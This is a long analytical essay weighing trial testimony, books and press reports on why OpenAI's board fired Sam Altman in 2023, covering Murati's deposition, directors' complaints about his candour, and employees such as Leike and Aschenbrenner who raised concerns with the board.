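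Sutskever also knew less about the episode than his memo suggested. At the deposition, Eddy asked him whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the Deployment Safety Board, and he said he didn't know. She then asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review. He said he had thought he knew at the time, but realised "in hindsight" that he hadn't. In 2025 the commentator thezvi wrote as though the model had skipped the panel, but Murati swore that it had not.

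An OpenAI representative told reporters that the matter was "not a big deal". If Murati's testimony is right, that fairly describes the outcome, because the panel reviewed the model. But the review happened because Murati doubted what Altman had told her and checked it, and a more trusting executive could have skipped the review in good faith. The independent directors also had reason to take the episode seriously after December 2022, when Toner found that features of GPT-4 had not received approvals Altman had told the board were in place.

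A better objection to the weight the directors gave this episode is that it isn't an example of what their public statement accused Altman of. The statement said he had not been candid with the board, but here he had misinformed an employee. The episode does support a general judgment about his reliability, which directors are entitled to care about.

### The testimony played on 6 May 2026

Murati did not appear in the courtroom. Lawyers had recorded her deposition in 2025, and the jury watched extracts on 6 May 2026, in the second week of the trial. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported her central complaint, which was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he was "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her and others. (Bloomberg Government has her saying that Musk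 was creating the chaos. This is almost certainly a slip, since Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, at about the time Murati joined the company.)

*Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that a lawyer asked Murati whether, by the autumn of 2023, she had found Altman candid, truthful and honest with her. "Not always," she said. She answered yes when asked whether he had undermined her as chief technology officer and whether he had pitted executives against one another.

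These answers match the accusations on the first page of the Altman memo. Much of the memo came from Murati, so they don't add a second source. But she has now repeated the central claims under oath, about events she took part in, so readers no longer have to rely on Sutskever's report of what she told him.

Murati also said that her criticism was "completely management related". She said she had a very hard job in a complex organisation and was asking Altman to lead clearly and "not undermine my ability to do my job". This closely matches the September 2022 document. It also counts against the popular theory that people worried about dangerous AI organised the firing, at least in Murati's case.

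Still, management and safety are harder to separate than her answer implies. The GPT-4 Turbo episode was a management problem because she could not rely on her boss's account of what the lawyers had said, but it also concerned whether a model would get a safety review. At a company like OpenAI, a chief executive who gives people conflicting information will sooner or later do it about safety, whatever his views on the subject.

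Her description was convenient for her too. Murati had helped bring Altman back, which would be much harder to defend if she had believed he was endangering the public. By 2026 she also ran Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that competes with OpenAI, which gave her a reason to speak badly of him. But she told the court that she had wanted him to remain chief executive. Her testimony would probably have been less mixed if she had only wanted to hurt Altman or only wanted to defend what she did in November 2023.

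### From interim chief executive to the first signature

Murati was interim chief executive for two days. The board replaced her after she quickly began working to bring Altman back, according to *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) from 凤凰网科技, a Chinese technology news site.

Murati's text messages from the weekend after the firing, which became trial exhibits, show that she had come to support Altman's return. Field counted 78 messages between the two over 14 hours, from early Sunday evening to Monday morning. During the night, Altman asked whether things were going in a good or bad direction. "Directionally very bad," she answered. "Sam this is very bad." She told him that the directors wanted a new chief executive in place that night, and that she hoped Satya Nadella, Microsoft's head, could "help undo this". The messages also indicate that she had rehired Altman, and that D'Angelo knew.

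Murati was also in touch with Microsoft. She told Nadella that she was not putting her name to something, apparently the directors' statement defending their decision. On Monday morning she wrote to Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign" and that Sutskever had signed "our petition". This was the letter in which staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Murati's signature was the first on it.

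Murati may have changed sides partly because the directors, by Hagey's account, did not explain their reasons when they asked her to take over. She testified that she pressed them for a fuller justification. In one of her overnight messages to Altman, she wrote that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he couldn't be chief executive. She signed the letter after that conversation, so she either found their case inadequate or thought that saving the company mattered more.

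Murati may also have been under personal pressure. An unnamed person with knowledge of the conversation told reporters that Altman had warned her his allies were "going all out" and "finding bad things" to damage her reputation. Altman says he does not recall it. The account would be serious if true, but it rests on one anonymous source and is too weak to explain her conduct.

The evidence is mixed on whether Murati ever wanted Altman dismissed. The simplest reading is that she didn't, which fits her testimony and the modest requests she made in 2022. But she also told Sutskever that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, which seems odd if she only wanted better meetings. And in Toner's 2024 account, both executives who confided in the directors doubted that Altman should lead the company, though that view may have been mainly Sutskever's.

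### Toner's criticism and Murati's defence

Toner testified that after the firing Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive", and had seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to their decision. Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow", Toner said, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". According to Toner, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" what it had done, and did not see that she was the person best placed to do that.

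Murati spent the weekend lobbying Microsoft and trying to get the board to resign, so "passive" is the wrong word for her. Toner's main point is stronger, that staff did not know their own chief technology officer had raised serious concerns about Altman. On that first Friday, Murati was the one person they might have believed. Still, it is doubtful that her word would have been enough. Employees had other reasons to want Altman back, including a share sale that an investor had put on hold, and knowing that Sutskever had taken part in the firing had not persuaded them.

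Murati defends both what she told the board and what she did after the firing. In April 2026 she told reporters that everything she had shared with the board was accurate, and that "I stand behind all of it". In her testimony, played the following month, she said that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" after the firing. At a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco on 4 June, according to 凤凰网科技, she said that she felt she had to act quickly once she realised the directors' decision might destroy the company, and that OpenAI would very probably have broken up otherwise. She said that, however chaotic it looked from outside, she had known at each point that she needed to provide stability and get the team working again.

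Murati could consistently believe that her boss misled people and that sacking him without warning would wreck the company. But her defence does not address Toner's complaint. The danger of collapse depended partly on what staff believed about the directors' reasons, and Murati knew more about those reasons than almost anyone else who signed the letter. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports that she argued at the same June event that the AI industry has too few structural checks. In November 2023 she had helped to defeat one of the few such checks that OpenAI had, though she could reasonably reply that the directors had used it badly.

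### Relying on a source who would not speak publicly

The directors treated Murati as both a witness and an ally, though she had agreed at most to be a witness. An employee who gives directors information in confidence does not commit herself to supporting the remedy they choose, or to defending it in front of her colleagues. The directors seem to have assumed that Murati had committed herself to both. According to thezvi's summary, they were counting on her support.

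Before they voted, the directors needed to know whether Murati thought Altman should go, whether she would tell staff that she had raised concerns, and if not, which of her documents they could use without naming her. They could have asked her, but no public account shows that they did. If she had answered no to the first two questions, they would have learned this on 15 November rather than 19 November, and could still have chosen something less drastic, such as an outside investigation while Altman stayed in his job.

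The directors added to the difficulty by making Murati interim chief executive, which gave their most important source the job of the man she had criticised. If they had then revealed her role as a source, Altman's supporters could have said that she had been rewarded for supplying evidence against him. Keeping it secret meant that she could not tell staff what she knew when she explained the firing, even if she had wanted to.

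Murati's evidence was no weaker after she changed sides. Her switch did not alter the content of Kwon's message, and she later repeated her main claims under oath. But the directors could no longer use her evidence in public. That was less of a risk for incidents that did not lead back to her, such as what Altman had told the board directly.

Boards should also listen to employees who are unwilling to be named. Murati had good reason to be careful if Altman had already responded to her feedback as Hagey describes, and most employees have far less protection than a chief technology officer, so a board that requires a public accuser will hear very little. Directors can act on a confidential report, but they need to confirm enough of it elsewhere to explain their decision when the source stays silent.

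The directors' silence did not protect Murati for long. Fortune (2024) reported that by the time she left OpenAI in September 2024, she was facing lingering resentment over her role in the firing, among other pressures. Her spokesperson disputed the account and said neither burnout nor management struggles played a part in her decision to leave.

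## What directors say they were not told

The independent directors also had complaints, which did not come from Sutskever or Murati, about what Altman had told them or left out while they were supervising him. These complaints bear on the board's public charge that he was "not consistently candid". Most of the public detail comes from Toner and McCauley. The jury in *Musk v. Altman* watched Toner's recorded deposition on 6 May 2026 and McCauley's the next day. Toner had made many of the same claims on a podcast two years earlier.

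Some of the directors' complaints are that Altman did not tell them something, and others are that he told them something untrue. A false statement is the more serious charge, but an omission can do as much damage. Either can be innocent, since a chief executive may think an event too small to report or may repeat a colleague's mistake in good faith.

### The release of ChatGPT

Toner testified that she learned of OpenAI's November 2022 release of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little about what the company was doing. But the episode helped persuade her that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*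 (Daily Journal, 2026) reported that she presented it as one example of a wider pattern of secrecy.

On The TED AI Show, Toner said that "the board was not informed in advance". She evidently meant the directors who worked outside OpenAI, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were three of the nine directors at the time. Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Sutskever, its chief scientist, almost certainly knew what it was about to launch. Either could have told the other directors, and apparently neither did, though Toner blames only Altman.

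Two other former directors supported Toner's account under oath. According to Heath, McCauley agreed that Altman not telling the board before the release was one of the incidents behind the firing. Zilis testified that she and the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, and that this was the first concern about Altman she raised inside the company. Zilis is not an ideal witness, because Musk is the father of her children, his lawyers represented her at the trial, and some of her answers there differed from her deposition. But she agrees here with Toner and McCauley, who have no such connection to Musk.

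Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the firing, answered the complaint in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project to learn how useful its models were in conversation. They added that it ran on GPT-3.5, which had already been available for more than eight months. They did not deny that the directors had been uninformed about the release.

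Taylor and Summers gave a good answer to part of Toner's complaint. OpenAI had shown the directors GPT-4, a much stronger model, in the summer of 2022, so management could honestly have thought that ChatGPT, a chat window for an older model, was not news. Few people expected the reaction it got. This explains why management might not have asked for the board's approval, but Toner objected that nobody had told the directors at all, which would have taken only a short email on the morning of the launch.

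The omission is well established, but it is fairly weak evidence against Altman because he said nothing false and the model was already in use. The omission matters mainly for what came afterwards, because if Zilis is right that the directors objected strongly, Altman then knew that they expected to be told about such things.

### Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund

OpenAI announced the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies, in 2021, according to TBPN Digest (2025). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* puts its size at $175 million. Altman owned the fund, although its name implied that OpenAI did.

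The directors learned by accident that Altman owned the fund. Toner testified that founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's own investors. D'Angelo emailed the board, including Altman, to find out, and the directors learned of Altman's ownership in the exchange that followed.

Accounts based on Hagey's book place the discovery in the summer of 2023, but they differ on the details. TBPN Digest reports that a director overheard someone mention the fund at a dinner party. Futurism describes "months of obfuscation" before the directors learned who owned it. If Altman took months to answer a simple question about ownership, that would be worse than the original omission. But in the testimony Heath published, Toner mentions only a "back-and-forth" and doesn't say how long it lasted.

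D'Angelo had been asking about fairness to investors. OpenAI was contributing to the fund, and its staff were giving time and expertise to the companies in it, but the benefits might not go back to the people who had invested in OpenAI. The answer raised another problem. Altman sat on the board as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI, and Toner said on the podcast that he was "constantly" claiming this. (OpenAI called such directors independent even if they worked there.)

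Altman said at the trial that he had never received any money from the fund and had "temporarily held the gp position" (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). The GP, or general partner, controls a fund and makes its investment decisions. Altman said he was the only executive without equity in OpenAI, and that putting anyone else in the position would have had "adverse tax consequences". He also said he stayed out of decisions on deals in which he had a personal interest.

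The tax explanation is plausible, and Toner did not claim that Altman made money from the fund. But it explains only why he owned the fund, not why he didn't tell the directors, who could have approved the arrangement in a few minutes. The arrangement also lasted a long time for one described as temporary, if he owned the fund from 2021 until D'Angelo asked about it in 2023.

It is less clear whether Altman also made a false statement. Toner testified that he had a financial stake in the fund, and she may have meant the share of profits that general partners usually take. But the fund was separate from OpenAI, so he could own it and truthfully say that he held no shares in the company. He still should have told the directors that he owned the fund, because they were relying on him to have no personal interest in how OpenAI used its money and staff, and OpenAI was giving some of both to the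 fund.

Molo also challenged the claim about shares. Tech Brew reports that Altman admitted at the trial to an indirect stake in OpenAI through an investment by Y Combinator, although he had told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity. An indirect holding is easy to overlook, so this is weak evidence of dishonesty, but it suggests that the directors should have asked him for a written list of his interests.

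### The GPT-4 approvals

At a meeting in December 2022, Altman told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved several contested features of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Toner asked for the documents. By Hagey's account, Altman had listed three features and the panel had approved only one. According to later reporting, one of the two unapproved features let customers fine-tune the model, or train it further for a particular task, and the other deployed it as a personal assistant.

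McCauley has confirmed under oath that Altman's assurance about the three features was a factor in the firing. The assurance is the best-supported example of what the board's public statement accused him of, because it was a specific claim to the directors and the records contradicted it.

Toner found the discrepancy by comparing Altman's claim with the panel's documents, which any director could have done. This worked because the panel kept records and Altman had made a specific claim, rather than saying only that the safety review was going well.

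OpenAI has not published those records, so outsiders depend on Toner's account of them. She probably read them correctly, because OpenAI has its own copies and an interest in correcting her, and its directors did not dispute the point when they replied to her in The Economist.

The records still can't show what Altman knew. Three features were going through a fairly new review process, and he may have confused them, or someone may have told him that the approvals were finished when they were only expected. Toner testified that the panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which implies that the process was disorganised at first, making an honest mistake more likely.

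Even an honest mistake would have left the directors believing that the panel had cleared two features when it had not. Toner said on the podcast that Altman gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes "on multiple occasions", which made it "basically impossible" to know how well the processes worked. (McCauley also agreed that he had not told them about a GPT-4 test in India that went ahead without the panel's review.)

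### The dispute over Toner's paper

According to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), Toner and her co-authors published a paper for policymakers in October 2023 that presented Anthropic's approach to AI safety more favourably than OpenAI's. Altman was unhappy about the paper, which came out while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating how OpenAI had used data to build its products.

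Altman had some reason to object to Toner's paper. It praised a competitor at OpenAI's expense, which directors rarely do to their own company in print. Even Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate". Altman could properly have told the other directors that Toner should leave and asked them to vote on it.

In Hagey's account, as thezvi summarises it, Altman tried to remove Toner from the board by telling Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave, which McCauley had not said. The directors found out by comparing their separate conversations with him. At her deposition, McCauley agreed that Altman had misrepresented her view and that this was one of the reasons for the firing.

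McCauley knows what she said about Toner, but she relied on someone else's account of what Altman told Sutskever. An early press report, milder than later ones, said the directors had concluded that Altman left a misleading perception of another member's opinion. Altman may have heard McCauley criticise the paper and taken this as support for removing Toner, or Sutskever may have understood more than Altman said. Toner's account leaves less room for a misunderstanding, since she said that Altman "started lying to other board members", in the plural, but she gave no details of the other conversations.

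No public document records what Altman said, so this claim has weaker support than the one about the GPT-4 approvals. If true, it is the most serious of the four. thezvi considers it enough on its own to require Altman's dismissal. The other incidents affected how much the directors knew about the company, but here the chief executive allegedly gave one director false information about another in order to remove a third, and a board can't supervise someone who chooses its members in this way.

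Toner already had a reason to distrust Altman on this subject. In April 2023, when Altman proposed that D'Angelo leave the board, Brockman gave a different reason, that D'Angelo being both a customer and a director was causing confusion inside the company. Toner persuaded Altman on the phone to discuss this with D'Angelo before anyone considered removing him. She testified that she later learned Altman had never tried to solve the problem and had complained to D'Angelo only that Poe used Anthropic's models. This was a broken promise rather than a misreported fact, but it helps explain why she was unwilling to give Altman the benefit of the doubt in October.

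### McCauley's three groups of concerns

McCauley, a director since November 2018, told the court that the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman. The Mendocino Voice (2026) lists these as resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She also described "repeated crisis events" and a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty.

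Altman may have been open about the matters in her first group, such as the search for new directors. The board considered several AI safety specialists, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, but could not agree on one, and TBPN Digest says the deadlock lasted a year. Toner agreed with a lawyer that Altman had dragged his feet, and said Altman generally proposed people with a background in commercial start-ups. Stalling to keep critics off the board would have been a serious problem, but a chief executive can reasonably think that a fast-growing company needs directors who have run one.

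Toner also testified that Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the political campaign of Will Hurd, the former congressman, while still expecting him to return to the board. She, McCauley and D'Angelo said it seemed very inappropriate, and Altman dropped the idea. Toner saw the proposal as a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence". It was a bad idea, because directors who have taken large sums from the chief executive will find it harder to dismiss him. But Altman told the directors about it and accepted their answer, so it counts slightly in his favour on candour.

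The third group of complaints came mostly from Sutskever and Murati, and McCauley had not witnessed most of what they described. She could explain why the complaints worried her, but her testimony doesn't make them more reliable.

Lawyers also supplied much of the wording in McCauley's testimony about particular incidents. In the passage Heath published, a lawyer described six incidents and she agreed that each had been a factor, usually with little more than a "yes". The word "misrepresentation" was the lawyer's. McCauley's answers are therefore good evidence of why she voted to fire Altman, but weaker evidence of exactly what he said. The Startup Fund was not one of the six, although Toner gave it as her second example on the podcast. The directors may have given it different weight, or the lawyer may have asked about it elsewhere.

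The four main complaints have quite different support.

| Complaint | Omission or false statement? | Support under oath | Documents | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman did not tell the outside directors about ChatGPT's release | Omission | Toner, McCauley and Zilis | None public | It was a research project using an existing model |
| Altman did not tell them he owned the Startup Fund | Omission, which may also have made his claim to have no financial interest misleading | Toner. Altman confirmed that he held the general partner position | D'Angelo's email to the board and the replies, which Toner described | The position was temporary and for tax reasons, and he received no money |
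| Altman said that the safety panel had approved three GPT-4 features | False statement | McCauley | The approval records Toner asked for, which are not public | No specific reply, but he denies trying to deceive the board |
| Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave | False statement | McCauley, who knew her own view but did not hear the conversation | None public | No specific reply, but he denies trying to deceive the board |

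### The exchange in The Economist

Toner and McCauley (2024) first set out their case together in May 2024, in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*. They wrote that they had joined the board "cautiously optimistic" that OpenAI's structure could be a model for others, but had since concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They called for government regulation. They also defended the firing, saying Altman's long-standing behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols.

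Their complaints about Altman don't support this conclusion very well. Commercial pressure might explain why a chief executive would hurry a model through safety review, but it has little to do with who owned the Startup Fund or what McCauley thought of Toner's paper. A dishonest chief executive could cause the same trouble at a charity with no investors. The events after the firing support their argument better, because investors and employees with shares to sell helped reverse the board's decision.

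Taylor and Summers replied four days later that they did not accept the two former directors' claims about events at OpenAI. They regretted that Toner kept returning to issues that the WilmerHale review had examined. They also said that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" (Kachwala, 2024, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*).

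Taylor and Summers were in a good position to judge how Altman behaved in 2024, but that is weak evidence of how he behaved in 2022 and 2023. A chief executive who has lost his job for a lack of candour and then got it back has every reason to be careful with the next board. Taylor and Summers also cited the review's finding that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, or statements to investors, customers and business partners. That list does not include statements to the board, which were what Toner and McCauley had complained about.

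McCauley testified that Altman had proposed Taylor as a director before the firing, and that she was concerned about whether Taylor could make decisions without favouring Altman. As she remembered it, Taylor himself had told D'Angelo that he had known Altman for a long time. The directors say Altman did not make that kind of disclosure to them about the fund. Taylor's openness makes him a more credible witness than McCauley's concern alone would suggest.

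### Altman's answers at the trial

On 12 May 2026, Altman denied that he had tried to deceive the board and said he had only wanted to "make safe AI and distribute it to humanity", according to California Insider. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he blamed "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and denied creating a "toxic culture of lying".

"Misunderstandings" could reasonably explain some of the incidents, including the GPT-4 approvals, if Altman had misheard the panel's decisions, and perhaps the conversation about McCauley. They don't explain the Startup Fund, because nobody had told the directors who owned it.

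Molo's questioning did little to test these explanations. He asked whether Altman always told the truth, then spent more than ten minutes on people who had called him dishonest, until the judge wanted to move on. Almost any witness will deny being a liar, so Molo could have learned more by asking who told Altman that the panel had approved all three features, or what exactly Altman had said to Sutskever about McCauley. The published accounts of the cross-examination don't include an answer to either question.

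The directors share the blame for the lack of specific answers. Altman testified that when they fired him, they told him only that he had not been consistently candid and that they would not go into why. They had feared he would fight back if he learned of their plans, but that doesn't explain why they could not have pressed him about the GPT-4 approvals in December 2022, when nobody was planning to dismiss him.

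Toner said on a podcast that Altman could always give an "innocuous sounding explanation" for any individual case, so he must have answered some of the directors' questions at the time. But neither she nor McCauley has described those explanations in any detail, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the directors were right to stop believing him.

### Whether the directors should have asked more

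Some of Altman's defenders think the directors, not Altman, were the problem. Sue Yoon, a former OpenAI director, called the board "a bunch of J.V. people who've never done anything" when speaking to reporters. (J.V., or junior varsity, is a school's second-string team.) Sutskever also called the board inexperienced.

This criticism has some merit. OpenAI had announced the Startup Fund publicly, but the directors apparently did not establish who owned it for about two years, until people at a dinner asked D'Angelo how it worked. Many boards require executives to declare their outside interests in writing every year. Under that rule, Altman would have had to disclose the fund or sign a false statement. The directors could also have required notice of every public launch and routinely asked for the safety panel's records.

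McCauley wrote in an email to the other directors that the board should be "increasing its level of scrutiny", and Toner says they spent 2023 trying to set up better structures and processes. But almost a year passed between the meeting about GPT-4 and the firing, and no public account describes the board adopting a firm reporting rule in that time. If Altman and Brockman blocked such rules, Toner and McCauley would strengthen their case considerably by naming them.

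Inexperience explains the incidents themselves much less well. D'Angelo ran his own company, and Hoffman had co-founded LinkedIn. Hoffman was still a director when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and if Zilis was right that the entire board objected, he had not known about the launch beforehand either. Directors can't ask about a launch they don't know is coming. Toner did ask about GPT-4, and that was how she learned that what Altman had told the board was wrong.

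Musk's lawyers called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert witness. He told the jury that a nonprofit's board oversees its managers rather than running the organisation, and that it was unacceptable for a chief executive not to give directors complete and reliable information. The principle is sound, but Schizer was not an independent judge of Altman, because Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour and he answered on the assumption that Molo's version of the facts was true. Part of that version, that OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, contradicts Murati's testimony.

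Brockman and Sutskever, the other insiders on the board, had also kept things from their colleagues. They and Altman have all confirmed to reporters that when Altman became chief executive, he agreed to resign if the other two thought he should. Brockman called the arrangement informal and said Altman had offered it unasked. The other directors were alarmed when they eventually learned of it, because it was their job to decide whether the chief executive should go. Sutskever had been part of the arrangement for years when he accused Altman of misleading people.

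Yoon also viewed Altman more charitably than the directors who fired him did. She said he was "not this Machiavellian villain" but could convince himself of the shifting claims in his sales pitches, to the point of "fecklessness". If she is right, he may have believed what he told the directors about GPT-4. They would still have needed to check his assurances against documents, and a part-time board could check only a few.

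## Other employees who approached directors, and the staff letter for Altman's return

Sutskever and Murati could reach the independent directors because of their rank. A handful of other employees also got a concern to a director. Most of the public evidence about them comes from Farrow and Marantz's reporting in The New Yorker and two books published in 2025, Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*. If many people had gone to the board, the directors would have had more than two executives' word to rely on when they fired Altman.

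### Office hours and the complaints of 2020

OpenAI once held office hours where employees could talk to directors, but these lapsed during the pandemic, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a retelling of Hao's book in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志. The directors had no systematic way to find out what was happening inside the company, and relied heavily on Altman's briefings and on people they happened to know. This description is credible because Hao interviewed about 260 people, more than 90 of them current or former OpenAI executives and employees.

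Office hours made it normal for staff to talk to a director, and once the office hours ended, anyone who did so was doing something unusual. They are a modest safeguard, though, because colleagues can see who goes in, and an employee with a complaint about the chief executive might well have stayed away.

As early as 2020, Dario Amodei, then vice president of research, and several colleagues separately took doubts about Altman to the board. Hao traces these doubts partly to Microsoft's 2019 investment. Some of Amodei's team thought the deal had given Microsoft wider access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had told them, and they feared that OpenAI would struggle to keep an unsafe model out of use. They also felt that the company was making big decisions before discussing them properly.

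Part of this was a complaint about candour, made three years before the firing. But the people making it were also in a long argument with the product staff about how fast to release GPT-3. They weren't especially open either. Amodei's team kept documents and chat channels that even other executives couldn't see. At the end of 2020 Amodei and several others left and went on to found Anthropic.

McCauley was already a director in 2020, but it isn't clear whether she heard these complaints herself or whether the board acted on them. A written record of the complaints would have let the directors check in 2023 whether Sutskever and Murati were describing an old problem or a new one.

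### The question about India

As McCauley was leaving a board meeting, an employee stopped her and asked whether she knew about the "breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing the required safety review. Farrow and Marantz identify the director as McCauley, and Hagey had published an outline of the incident in The Wall Street Journal a year earlier. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* reports that Altman attended the meeting without mentioning the release, and that an independent director learned of it only afterwards, from the employee. The meeting probably took place in the winter of 2022, when Altman also gave the board his assurance about the GPT-4 approvals.

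Writers use different names for what Microsoft released, but they probably mean the same product. Farrow and Marantz call it an early ChatGPT, Hagey calls it a test of GPT-4, and thezvi identifies it as Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft was developing for its search engine. thezvi also argues that the release may have affected all later models because records of it entered their training data. This is speculative, but skipping the safety review was serious either way.

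Microsoft made the release, so the complaint against Altman is that he attended the meeting without mentioning it, which assumes he knew. He probably did, because the employee who asked about the breach seems to have expected a director to have heard of it already. If ordinary staff were talking about it, the chief executive had presumably heard too, but nobody has published proof of that.

The employee is anonymous, but McCauley has confirmed under oath that Altman did not tell the directors about India and that this contributed to his firing. The employee's account is therefore the best supported of the contacts from staff below the top two executives.

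The directors found out about a skipped safety review almost by accident. The employee happened to be near McCauley and asked a question, assuming she already knew about the review, and may not have meant to complain about anyone. McCauley came to the office little more often than the board met, so there can't have been many such chances.

### Leike's email and the promised computing power

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, emailed the directors to say that the company was putting product and revenue first. A named source and a document support this account.

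Leike still held this view when he left in 2024. *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him publicly accusing OpenAI of letting safety culture and processes "take a back seat to shiny products". He had written to the directors a year earlier, so he can't have invented the criticism to explain his resignation.

His email was about priorities. OpenAI's directors needed to hear such concerns because of its nonprofit mission, although directors of an ordinary company could have treated the email as a researcher's grumble about the sales department. The email was still hard to act on, because Altman had a reasonable answer. In a late 2019 memo, which Hao quotes, he wrote that OpenAI should make more money in order to do more research, and not the other way round. A director would have needed something more specific to test whether Altman was following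 that principle.

Leike's next known complaint was more specific, but it apparently never reached the independent directors. In July 2023, OpenAI created a superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than humans. It publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained to Murati that the team wasn't getting the computing power OpenAI had promised. He later repeated the complaint publicly. In *OpenAI: Exodus*, thezvi summarises him as saying that the company had starved the team of resources.

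This complaint also has a named source, but its date isn't public. Taking it to Murati was normal, since she was the chief technology officer. It is odder that the complaint went no further, because Sutskever ran the team with Leike and sat on the board with the independent directors until November 2023. Leike may have complained after Sutskever lost his seat, or Sutskever may have thought his memos covered more important matters. If the independent directors had known, they could easily have checked the claim by asking for the figures, as Toner had asked for the GPT-4 approvals, because OpenAI's promise included a number.

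### Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the superalignment team, said in a June 2024 podcast interview that OpenAI punished him for writing to directors. Transformer reported his account in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its algorithmic secrets or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, who mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, after what he described as a major security incident at OpenAI, he sent the memo to a couple of directors.

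The directors seem to have taken it seriously. "Apparently, the board hassled leadership about security," Aschenbrenner said. He then learned that management was very unhappy with him for going to the board, and human resources gave him an official warning. He said human resources called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, also covers his account.

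OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner several months later, after he shared a document on safety and security planning with outside researchers. Futurism's *Puppet Masters* reports that the company objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, which it considered confidential. Aschenbrenner replied that OpenAI had already published a similar timetable, that he had removed anything sensitive, and that staff often shared such documents at the time. He said the company told him the security memo was the reason it was firing him rather than just warning him again.

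OpenAI did not respond to Transformer. It has said elsewhere that the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal and that it disagrees with many of his claims about its work.

Aschenbrenner is a named source describing his own experience, but outsiders can't check his account against the company's personnel file. He may have been careless with the planning document, which would give OpenAI a separate reason for firing him. But OpenAI's denial covers only the dismissal, not the earlier warning. If human resources did warn him for writing to directors, that was wrong whatever he did later, because management answers to the board and shouldn't decide what the board may read.

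The published accounts don't show whether he sent the memo before or after Altman's firing. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, several months after the warning, so he most likely sent it in the second half of 2023. If he sent it before 17 November, it went to the board that fired Altman, and the warning would support Toner's statement that staff feared retaliation. If he sent it after 21 November, it went to Taylor's board and played no part in the firing. Without a firmer date, the memo shouldn't count as one of the directors' reasons for firing Altman.

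The directors may also have exposed him without meaning to. Some of the company's leaders had already read his memo, so when directors began asking about the same weaknesses, it was easy to guess who had written to them. (The risk hasn't gone away: three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI in 2026 said their treatment would make others afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.)

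### The Washington Post report

In December 2023, three weeks after the firing, The Washington Post reported, citing anonymous sources, that senior employees had complained to the board that Altman was psychologically abusive and had caused delays. The newspaper also reported that staff feared retaliation, and it described the complaints as a major factor in the directors' decision.

Later testimony has supported much of the Post's report, but it's hard to tell how many employees' complaints it described. In 2024, Toner attributed the same phrase, "psychological abuse," to two executives, almost certainly Sutskever and Murati. If they were the senior employees in the Post's report, it was an early account of their complaints and adds no new witnesses.

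There is some evidence of a wider group. In Hao's account, the three independent directors reviewed feedback from several executives before they decided, but "several" could mean Sutskever, Murati and one or two others.

The phrase may be older than the 2023 complaints. Nolan, citing Hao's book, writes that Dario and Daniela Amodei had described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". People from two periods at OpenAI may have reached the same description independently, which would make it more believable, or the later group may have picked it up from earlier colleagues.

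Employees know whether they fear retaliation, and Murati's reported experience with human resources would have given others a reason to fear it. But their fear doesn't establish that Altman had punished any of them.

Hao adds that the directors considered milder responses to the complaints. Toner suggested setting Altman more specific goals and assessing him again after 12 months. Sutskever objected that Altman would meet the goals and the management problems would remain. The directors also discussed having Brockman leave the board. Considering these options counts in the directors' favour, though none of them involved checking whether the complaints were true.

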